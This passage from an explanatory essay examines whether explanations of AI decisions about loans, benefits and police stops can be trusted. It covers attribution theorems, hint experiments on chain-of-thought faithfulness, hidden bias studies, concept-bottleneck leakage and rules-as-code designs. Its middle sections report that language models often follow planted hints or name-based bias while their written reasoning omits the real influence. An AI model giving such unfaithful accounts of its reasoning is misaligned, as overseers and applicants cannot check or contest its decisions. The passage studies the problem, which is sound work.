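A notice can also change because of chance in training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model with two closely related inputs, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. If a lender retrains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, each input can rank as more important than the other about half the time. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

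They also proved that no method can fully avoid it. Suppose one model relies more on the first input, and an equally good model relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about one of the models, unless it declares a tie. Their solution is to average over many models, preferably at least 25, and accept ties between such inputs.

The theorem concerns rankings for a whole model, not reasons for one refusal, but similar instability could affect a notice. The notice could still correctly describe the model that refused the applicant. If a lender decides with one model but reports an explanation averaged over 25 models, that explanation could be more stable but less accurate about the decision.

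### What attributions fail to reveal

An applicant who reads that her income counted in her favour might conclude that a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this conclusion is not generally justified for methods with two properties that Shapley values share:

- The attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score over the baseline.
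- If a model simply adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

Suppose two models use only income to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. Both give her a score of 0.5, and both average 0.3 over the people in the baseline. The attributions must add up to the difference, so income gets +0.2 in each model. But a small raise would increase her score in the first model and lower it in the second, where the score dips just above her income. She therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a small raise would help her.

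The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Imagine an auditor who sees only the attributions and has to decide whether a model behaves in one way near the applicant's case or in another, for example whether a higher income helps or hurts. Let p be the chance that the auditor correctly recognises the first kind of model, and q the chance of correctly recognising the second, each in the worst case. Then:

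p + q ≤ 1

Someone who tosses a coin and ignores the attributions also gets p + q = 1, so the auditor is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about. The proof would work similarly for inputs with more than a few separate values. Second, the set of possible models includes ones that behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and then follow straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement.

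The proof relies on the fact that, under these assumptions, a model can be changed further away from the applicant without changing its behaviour nearby. Such changes can give the model's average over the baseline, and therefore its attribution, any chosen value. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant can thus receive the same attribution.

This is a worst-case result, and real training might not produce such awkward models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and the related method of integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that examine only small changes around a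 case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but not on images.

The theorem does not apply to some cases, including the three-variable route formula, whose inputs are only yes or no. For a linear model, where each input has a fixed weight, the usual methods all recover its behaviour exactly. For a model whose output changes smoothly, the slope at the applicant's own values gives correct answers to questions about sufficiently small changes. An auditor who can run the model on enough altered inputs does not need attributions. In one example with ten inputs and a limit on how fast the score can change, an auditor using about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models that respond noticeably to a 5% change, without falsely flagging any that do not respond.

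Shapley values still correctly describe how a score differs from a baseline, which may be what a lender wants to know. But the result means that a lender could not prove that a complex model ignores a forbidden input, such as religion, by showing that the input's Shapley value is zero.

### From the model to the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists often overlook this. A scientist trains a model that predicts well, finds out which inputs it relies on, and concludes that those inputs help to produce the outcome in the real world. The argument against that conclusion has five steps:

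1. Reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens in the world.
2. Faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model.
3. Two models can make identical predictions in different ways, only one of which resembles how the world works.
4. Both models can then be perfectly reliable and have perfectly faithful explanations, although only one of the explanations describes the world.
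5. So a scientist who knows only that a model is reliable and its explanation faithful cannot tell whether the explanation describes the world.

One example resembles the pneumonia model that learned to detect a metal token. Explanations correctly showed that neural networks for detecting a viral lung infection relied partly on the markers for the left or right side of the body. Researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between images. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, which exposed the problem.

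Testing at more hospitals would not expose every such problem. If sick patients lay in a different position from healthy ones at every hospital, a network could rely on position and pass every test. To discover this, someone would have to suspect that position mattered and then, for instance, find a ward that X-rays every patient in the same position.

Oh and Jin are writing about science, but police could make the same mistake. Suppose the route model is correct for 80% of the drivers it flags, and a faithful explanation shows that it relied mainly on the back road. An officer might conclude that using the back road is itself suspicious.

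A defender of the model could reply that the police need to know only whether the car contains drugs, not why the road matters. A reliable prediction is evidence of that even if nobody understands the mechanism. Courts accept a trained dog's alert on much the same basis. Oh and Jin accept this reply for predictions, and disagree only when someone makes a claim about how the world works.

The reply defends the flag convincingly, at least for those who accept that statistics can justify a search, but it defends the reason given for the flag less convincingly. Suppose the back road predicts smuggling only because smugglers hire cars from a firm whose depot is on that road. The driver owns her car, so an officer who knew about the depot could see that she was probably an exception. But he would learn from the explanation only that the back road counted heavily.

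Testing the model separately on drivers who own their cars would help, but the police could do this only after someone had thought of the difference and recorded who owned each car. The attribution would not have shown the difference, since ownership was never an input.

A developer could also restrict the model to inputs that investigators have independent reasons to connect with smuggling. Oh and Jin answer that a faithful explanation would then describe the world only because the developer built that knowledge into the model. This is a drawback for a scientist who hoped to discover the mechanism from the model. It is much less of a drawback for a police stop, because an investigator can state the assumed connection in court and the driver's lawyer can challenge it.

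## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences that people can read without statistical training. In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses one to recommend whether to grant housing benefit. The office asks for three payslips, but its rules let it accept two if they make the person's income clear. Daniel Clarke sends two. The model recommends refusal and gives the missing payslip as the reason. A tester then changes "Daniel" to "Danielle" throughout the file and runs the model again. This time it recommends approval and gives as its reason that two payslips are enough to show the applicant's income.

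An official who read only one of the reasons would probably accept it, since the file does lack a payslip and the rules do allow two. Someone would have to compare the two runs to see the effect of the name.

### Where a written reason comes from

Each token a language model writes depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length.

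The steps can influence the answer because the model generates the answer from the text that includes them. But the answer also depends directly on the prompt, so Daniel's name could affect the recommendation without leaving any trace in the steps. The name could also affect which steps the model writes, such as whether it treats the missing payslip as serious. A reason that the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer.

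A language model generates both a recommendation and the written reason for it as outputs. As with citations, only an experiment can show whether the reason describes what influenced the recommendation.

### The hint experiment

Researchers usually plant a cue, or hint, whose influence they can detect. The version in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
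2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option, for example a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If 100 answers switched and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 of them, the acknowledgement rate is 25%.

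Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young, they used BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and added features that favoured a particular answer. For instance, they attributed an answer to an authority, or arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

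In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Young reports that when a hint had influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model acknowledged it only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint, so length and detail don't show that an explanation is complete.

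Young's own study covered 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in about 70%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
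| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These rates are for the reasoning, but an official may see only the final answer. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. So even if the model's reasoning mentioned Daniel's name as a factor, his refusal letter might not.

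Anthropic has said in the documentation for several later Claude models that such tests no longer tell it much, because the models rarely follow the hints. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that all of them still followed hints. Newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones in the 2025 study. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most, yet they rarely acknowledged them. (Developers show only a summary of the newest models' reasoning, so the full text may mention hints that the summary leaves out.)

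All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because a model can get a question right on a second attempt without the hint. When Redwood removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly on its own, a gap of 19 points remained. This is a problem for official decisions because it suggests that an influence may be hardest to detect when the outcome looks right.

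The percentages are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the 2025 study but 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. As with citation checks, the result also depends on which model acts as judge. Redwood's rate for R1 was much higher than the 2025 study's when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but similar when the older Claude 3 Opus was. Redwood also found that R1 followed wrong hints far less often than the 2025 study reported, and could not explain why. Comparisons between models scored by the same judge are more reliable than any single rate.

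Daniel's name also differs from most of these hints because the model finds the name in a document and has to infer his sex from it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested both differences on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They gave each model information about a user's values and asked for advice, for example on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees. When an answer followed the user's leaning, they checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer.

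Every model did this 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the information came from a retrieved document than when the same text was in the user's message. Every model also did it less often when it had to infer the leaning from material such as raw emails than when a summary stated it. Instructing the models to state how each source shaped the answer did not reliably help. Daniel's case has both unfavourable conditions, but a model that adapts to a user's views may not behave like one that is biased about an applicant.

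### Explanations that help to predict answers

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

In their test, a model reads a description of a person, answers a question such as whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar patient who differs in at most two features and predicts what the first model will say. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

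gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%.

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, an improvement of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations produced a gain 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, which suggests that they contain information another model could not work out. But most of the gain remained after the swap, so much of it came from information that any capable model could supply.

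Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% were so misleading that all five predictors gave the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

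Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes. However, hidden social bias did not explain most of the failures. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their sex, race or age did not.

### Why both findings can be right

Suppose the benefits model behaves like this:

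| Payslips | Daniel | Danielle |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Refuse | Approve |
| Three | Approve | Approve |

The missing payslip is a cause of Daniel's refusal, because the model would have approved him if he had sent it. His name is also a cause, because the model approves Danielle with two payslips. An observer who knows only that the model refused Daniel, and so expects it to refuse similar applicants, is wrong about all three other cases. An observer who also reads the stated reason correctly expects approval for both applicants with three payslips and is wrong only about Danielle with two. The reason removes two of the three errors, a gain of 67%. A hint experiment would test only the change of name, so the same reason would count as unfaithful.

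Hint experiments include only cases where a known influence changed the answer, so they cannot show how often hidden influences matter in ordinary use. The prediction test averages over many ordinary changes, so an explanation can score well while omitting a trait that matters in only a few of them. A good average is not enough to meet the basis condition, because Daniel is entitled to ask about his own refusal.

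Progress on tests with planted hints may also fail to carry over to ordinary questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 points on more general questions. They search for influences that nobody planted by having an AI agent edit real prompts and measure the effect. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two of the code's parameters. A full investigation costs about one or two dollars.

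### Tasks that require written reasoning

Some researchers argue that a model's written reasoning deserves more trust when a task is hard. A model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, so a reader can see at least part of the work that led to the answer. On an easy task, the model could reach the same answer without the text.

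Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found evidence that a model's written reasoning can steer its answer. They took solutions that a model had got right, changed one step (for example, a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model followed the altered step to a wrong answer, the text had steered it. Gemma-2-9B did this in 3.9% of attempts on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. When they changed only numbers, the rate reached 64.5% on difficult arithmetic.

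The models in that study had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and whether a model relies on its written steps depends on how hard the task is for that model. A stronger model might find the same arithmetic easy and ignore the altered step. A hint can also make reasoning unnecessary. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a hint raised a small Qwen model's agreement with the suggested answer from 37% to 95%, and most of the model's written steps then had no noticeable effect on its answer.

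Other evidence suggests that a model doesn't always need to write down its intermediate work. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler tokens, which contain no information about the problem. On one task, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0%. The extra tokens apparently let the model do computation that nobody could read.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that reasoning can also be necessary without being complete. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in these pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly when its answer did.

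Daniel's case is easy in this sense, since the model only has to count payslips and judge whether two are enough. The argument from difficulty therefore gives little reason to trust the model's explanation. The argument would apply better if the model had to calculate his benefit from a year of irregular earnings, because an error in the written sums would probably change the amount. Even then, his name could affect whether the model accepted his evidence.

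### Unmentioned traits in decisions about people

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for hidden influences on hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models. A program proposed traits that might matter, wrote two versions of each file that differed in one trait, and compared the decisions. The program reported a trait if changing it significantly shifted the decisions and the model's reasoning mentioned it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

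Claude Sonnet 4 evaluated two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, giving the applicant's debt relative to income as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

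In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women by about 3 to 5 percentage points, usually without citing gender, and five favoured applicants with signs of a Black identity by similar amounts. Two models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone. Grok 4.1 Fast cited such factors more often than the other models did. It mentioned one race-related trait in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that it was still biased.

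The loan and admission files were synthetic, and some edits may have changed more than the intended trait. But when the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias secretly, their method detected the bias in 85% of cases, and it never reported an openly stated bias as hidden.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found differences of up to 12% in interview rates between demographic groups when they added realistic details about the employer, even though they had told the models not to discriminate. Removing names did not solve the problem, because the models also responded to candidates' links to a historically Black college. The models' written reasoning justified the biased outcomes in neutral terms.

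These differences favoured women and Black candidates, but other systems have shown the opposite pattern. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of résumé search software that favoured names associated with White people in 85% of comparisons. An employer therefore cannot assume it knows which applicants a hidden bias will hurt.

Language models' immigration decisions may depend on how much discretion the rules leave. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less favourable to men and to people who spoke poor English, and the estimated effects were larger than for human participants. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) gave eight models explicit eligibility rules and added emotional stories to the files. The stories shifted outcomes by only 0.8% on average and had no effect on the models' judgments of whether an asylum claim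 met a 365-day deadline. A clear deadline probably leaves less room for an emotional story, a name or a nationality to affect the decision, though a story is a different kind of influence from the other two.

None of these studies covers police decisions, so they give no direct estimate for a model that writes reasons for stopping the driver.

### Testing Daniel's refusal

A single reversal does not prove that Daniel's name mattered, because a model can give different answers when run twice on the same file. A tester would need many files, preferably borderline ones. *MIRAGE* (2026) uses a loan applicant whose credit score is 12 points too low and whose debt is slightly too high, so the lending rules could support either refusal or further review. Two payslips leave similar room for discretion.

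Suppose the tester runs 1,000 such files, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model refuses only the man in 60 files and only the woman in 20, so it refuses men 4 percentage points more often. If the names made no difference, these 80 files should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. Using many pairs of names would help rule out other explanations, such as the age or social class that one name suggests. The tester could then read the model's reasons in the 80 files and count how many mention the applicant's sex.

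That result would describe the model in general, so Daniel would also want repeated runs on his own file. If the model refused him in 70 of 100 runs but refused Danielle in only 30, the name would clearly have affected his chances.

The stated reason would still meet the fact condition, because the payslip is missing. It would arguably also meet the support condition, because the rules allow a refusal on that ground. It would not fully meet the basis condition, because his name affected whether the model treated the missing payslip as decisive. An appeals officer who only compared the letter with the file would find two payslips and uphold the refusal.

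## Limiting by design what a model can rely on

The model read Daniel Clarke's whole file, including his name, so his name could have affected the decision to refuse him. A developer who does not want to depend on a model's stated reasons can limit what the model can rely on. Some designs barely restrict the decision, while others use rules that anyone can read for the last step.

### Deleting forbidden inputs

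The simplest design removes the inputs that must not count, such as name, sex or place of birth. It often fails because of proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about an excluded one. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding and warns that it can lead to discrimination even when nobody has recognised it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names in CVs and browsing histories as examples, which can both reveal gender or similar traits.

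In an invented county, 200 of every 1,000 drivers were born abroad. They smuggle no more often than other drivers, but police search them five times as often, so police have recorded contraband for 10% of them and 2% of the others. The developer of a route model deletes place of birth from the data but keeps each driver's home district and a record of monthly money transfers abroad. Of the drivers born abroad, 80% live in the Riverside district and 90% send money abroad, compared with 10% and 5% of the others.

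Suppose the model learns the recorded rate for each combination of inputs, and that within each group the two inputs are unrelated to each other and to the finds. Its average scores are then:

| Inputs the model can use | Drivers born abroad | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 10% | 2% |
| District | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| District and money transfers | 8.4% | 2.4% |

When the model uses both permitted inputs, it still scores drivers born abroad about three and a half times as high as the others. Of the 148 drivers who live in Riverside and send money abroad, 144 were born abroad, so the model can almost recover the deleted input from the other two.

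The developer could delete the proxies too, but inputs that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. Some proxies are also genuinely connected to the offence, so deleting them makes the model less accurate. And the developer can't identify the proxies without knowing where people were born.

Limiting what a model can rely on is even harder with images, because they have no columns for a developer to delete. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to study the problem described earlier, in which a model recognises the hospital. If a third of patients at one hospital have pneumonia but only one in a hundred do at another, a model that can tell the hospitals apart can predict pneumonia quite well without using anything in the lungs.

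*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove misleading cues. The researchers avoided comparing children with adults, excluded low-resolution images taken from PDF files, and cropped the X-rays to the lungs. Their networks still used signs of where an image came from to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia. The researchers suggest that one cue may have been a separate X-ray machine for the COVID-19 ward. Choosing more similar hospitals may not help either. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models trained on images from a single region also did well on familiar data and badly on data from elsewhere.

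Deleting an input therefore ensures none of the four conditions. It does guarantee that changing only that input would not change the score, and a developer can prove this by showing the list of inputs, but the guarantee does little for a driver from Riverside.

### Training for stable relations

Another approach is to keep all the inputs but try to train the model to ignore the unreliable ones. Suppose police searched every car at a northern checkpoint one year and every car at a southern checkpoint the next. Passing the northern checkpoint would predict contraband only in the first year's records, while having a hidden compartment would predict it in both years. A model that used only relationships that held in both years should work better in a third.

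Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, turns this idea into a training method. Where ordinary training pools all past cases, this method keeps those from different places or periods apart, as separate "environments". As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) explains, it looks for a way of representing the inputs, φ, for which a single classifier, w, is the best possible one in every environment:

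minimise the sum of errorₑ(w, φ) over all environments e, on condition that no other w gives a lower errorₑ in any of them

The checkpoint fails this condition because the best weight for it in one year is wrong in the other. The condition is hard to apply in practice. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that the models that satisfy it are difficult to characterise in general, and developers use simplified versions.

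A common test uses handwritten digits in two colours. During training, the colour is a better guide to the right answer than the shape, but in the final test it misleads. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports these errors for one version of the test, where lower is better:

| Training method | Error in training | Error in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.13 | 0.73 |
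| Invariant risk minimisation, first procedure | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, second procedure | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Ideal reference model | 0.22 | 0.24 |

An error of 0.69 is what a model gets by giving every image a 50% chance of belonging to either class. With the first procedure, the model had apparently become stable by learning nothing. The second procedure did better than ordinary training but was still far from the ideal. (An alternative method that the same paper proposes reached 0.29.)

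*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) also gives a theoretical reason for disappointment. It proved that a model can match the ideal stable predictor on nearly all its training data, and so look almost perfectly stable. On cases that differ enough from that data, where the developer wanted stability, the same model can still behave like an ordinarily trained one.

Broader comparisons were also discouraging. In 2021, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised methods on standard image tests. In 2024, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested models on 16 tasks in areas such as health and employment. Models that used every available input predicted better than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome, even in new places. However, *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*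 (2024) concludes that choosing causally related predictors can help clinical models work in new settings, partly because it leaves out variables that differ between settings. This approach requires experts who already know the causes well enough to diagram them.

Even a perfect method would not produce verifiable facts about a person. Debt may cause some people to smuggle, and the relation may hold in every country, but being in debt is not something the driver did at the border. Recital 42 of the AI Act lists level of debt among the characteristics that cannot by themselves justify a prediction.

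Restricting a model to causes could remove the best evidence. One approach in the scoping review keeps only the causes of an outcome and drops its consequences, which makes sense for predicting a disease before it develops. But evidence of a crime consists largely of the crime's consequences, such as the smell of drugs or a package in a hidden compartment. Training for stable relations can strengthen the support condition, since a relation that holds in more places is a better reason for a conclusion, but it does little for the other three conditions.

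### Models that people can read in full

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read instead of building opaque ones and explaining them afterwards. A readable model is its own explanation, whereas an opaque model has to be explained by a separate, simpler description. If that description matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. Otherwise, the description is wrong about the model's decisions for some people, and nobody can easily tell which people.

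Rudin argues that readable models are often about as accurate as less readable ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, contrary to the usual objection. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool that American courts use. Similarly, in the New York stop records, a rule with three of the officers' reasons found weapons nearly as well as the full statistical model.

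*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) casts doubt on whether high-stakes decisions ever need an opaque model, and says that most people who use machine learning do not try to build a readable one. If so, many agencies that claim a readable model would be less accurate have never measured the difference. The argument is much weaker for photographs and free text, where a single pixel or word means too little to be useful in a short list of rules.

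For the driver, a readable model could be a point score, with a stop at five points or more:

| Entry in the file | Points |
|---|---|
| An officer saw her accept illegal drugs | 4 |
| An officer saw her pay cash for a package through a car window | 2 |
| A named witness reported her | 2 |
| She made a short night trip by the back road | 1 |
| She has a confirmed ordinary reason for the trip | −3 |

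The trip and the cash payment give her three points, so the patrol does not stop her. If a detective also saw her accept the pills, she has seven points and the patrol stops her. Anyone can work out on paper that this stop depended on the detective's observation, and that the patrol will never stop a driver for a night trip alone.

Readers can also find mistakes in the rules. If the driver works at the hospital in the border town, confirming her reason for the trip lowers her score to four points, and the patrol lets her go despite the drugs. Her job explains the trip but not the drugs, so the deduction should cancel only the point for the trip. A lawyer can see this without data or knowledge of machine learning. A similar mistake in a large neural network might go unnoticed for years.

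A readable model of this kind meets the basis condition from its inputs onward, and if the agency publishes the model, it also meets much of the checking condition. It does not ensure that the other two conditions are met, because the detective's note may be false and the points may give weight to factors that do not deserve it. Rudin's list, for example, is readable, but its first rule predicts an arrest from age and sex alone.

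### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model tries to extend this readability to images. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions in sequence:

ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is a list of predicted concepts that people named, and ŷ is the decision. For the man on the station platform, the first function might estimate whether he walked the same stretch several times and whether he kept a hand inside his jacket. The second function would decide from those estimates alone. A reviewer who saw that his hand was in plain view could correct that estimate, and the model would recalculate its decision.

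This works only if the concept values contain no information beyond the concepts themselves. Suppose the model estimates "hand inside jacket" at 0.81 for men at one station and 0.89 for men at another. A reviewer would read both as "probably yes". But the second function can learn to treat values above 0.85 as more suspicious, which makes the decision depend on the station. Researchers call this leakage. Training encourages it because any extra information that helps the second function reduces the error.

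*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that recognised men in photographs partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". According to the paper, this kind of leakage is hard to detect because it does not make the model perform worse. Leakage can occur even when the concepts are accurate, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Estimates of 0.81 and 0.89 could both be correct as yes-or-no answers, yet the difference between them could carry extra information.

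One way to measure leakage is to ask whether a model does better than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as:

leakage = accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with the true concepts (or zero, if that is negative)

If someone who knew the true concepts could reach at most 80% and the model reaches 88%, the extra eight points must come from something other than the concepts. Correcting a concept can then make the decision worse, because it removes hidden information that the second function depends on.

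Low leakage does not prove that a model uses its concepts, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true ones did. The standard design scored 0.052 and two variants scored about 0.1. A fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer directly from the image, so its concepts had little to do with the decision.

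The most direct remedy is to convert each concept to a yes or no before passing it to the second function. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reviews this approach among others. The values 0.81 and 0.89 then both become "yes", and the difference between the stations disappears. Some information could still get through if the model made more false "yes" errors at one station. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence which decisions, so "young" could not affect a judgement about sex.

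*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more recent design that showed no sign of leakage in two tests, while an older design leaked strongly. The first test shuffled the concepts so that their values lost their meaning. A model that relied on that meaning should then be right only 10% of the time on images from ten categories. The second test replaced predicted concepts with true ones, which should reduce accuracy if the model had depended on hidden information. The images showed everyday objects, though, which are much easier to describe in agreed concepts than suspicious behaviour is.

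*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that confining the second function to the concepts can also substantially reduce performance. That may be acceptable in the case of the man on the platform. If the named behaviours are not enough to identify a dangerous person, a law that requires facts about conduct arguably should not let the model use other, unnamed information to do so.

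A concept bottleneck with no leakage or bypass meets the basis condition for the step from concepts to decision. It also makes the fact condition easier to check, because a reviewer can compare each concept with the footage. It does not settle whether a hand inside a jacket justifies a stop.

### Extracting facts and applying fixed rules

Benefit offices mostly deal with documents, and their rules already exist in writing, so a stronger design is possible in which a language model finds the facts and an ordinary program applies the rules. Using a program to apply the rules is an old idea, which Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trace to a 1986 project that wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. Language models add a way to get facts out of letters and payslips without a clerk typing them in.

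Suppose Ruth Perry, an invented applicant with two children, applies for SNAP, the main American food-assistance programme, in a state that applies the federal income limits unchanged. A language model reads her documents and fills in a table:

| Fact | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People in the household | 3 | Application form, page 1 |
| Anyone elderly or disabled | No | Application form, page 2 |
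| Monthly wages before tax | $2,800 | October payslip, line 1 |
| Travel expenses repaid by employer | $250 | October payslip, line 2 |

The program then applies the rules, using the limits in USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a US Department of Agriculture memorandum for the year from October 2026:

1. Nobody in the household is elderly or disabled, so it must pass a test of gross income first, as Arkansas Department of Human Services' *SNAP Eligibility* (2026) explains.
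2. Gross income leaves out types of income that the law excludes, and repaid travel expenses are one of them. Her gross income is therefore $2,800, below the limit of $2,960 for three people.
3. The program subtracts 20% of her wages ($560) and a standard deduction of $217. Her net income is $2,023, below the limit of $2,277.
4. The household passes both income tests.

Now suppose the model wrongly records her wages as $3,050 because it added the travel expenses. That is above $2,960, so the program refuses her. The language model is still opaque, and nobody can say why it added the two lines, but an appeals officer doesn't need to know why to compare the figure with the payslip, correct it and run the program again.

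The program that decides Ruth's case has no input for a name, unlike the model that refused Daniel. Her name could affect the decision only by changing an entry in the table. A tester could check for this by replacing the name throughout the documents and comparing the new table with the original.

The design comes closer than the others to securing all four conditions. The sources let a reviewer check the facts. The law supplies the support, because it specifies which facts entitle someone to the benefit. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, emphasise the basis condition. When a program computes the answer, its steps are guaranteed to be the ones that produced it, which is not guaranteed for a language model's written reasoning.

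An outsider also needs the program to check a decision. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reported that no US government agency made its eligibility code open source, so an applicant could check every fact in the table and still be unable to check the calculation.

### How well extraction and rules work

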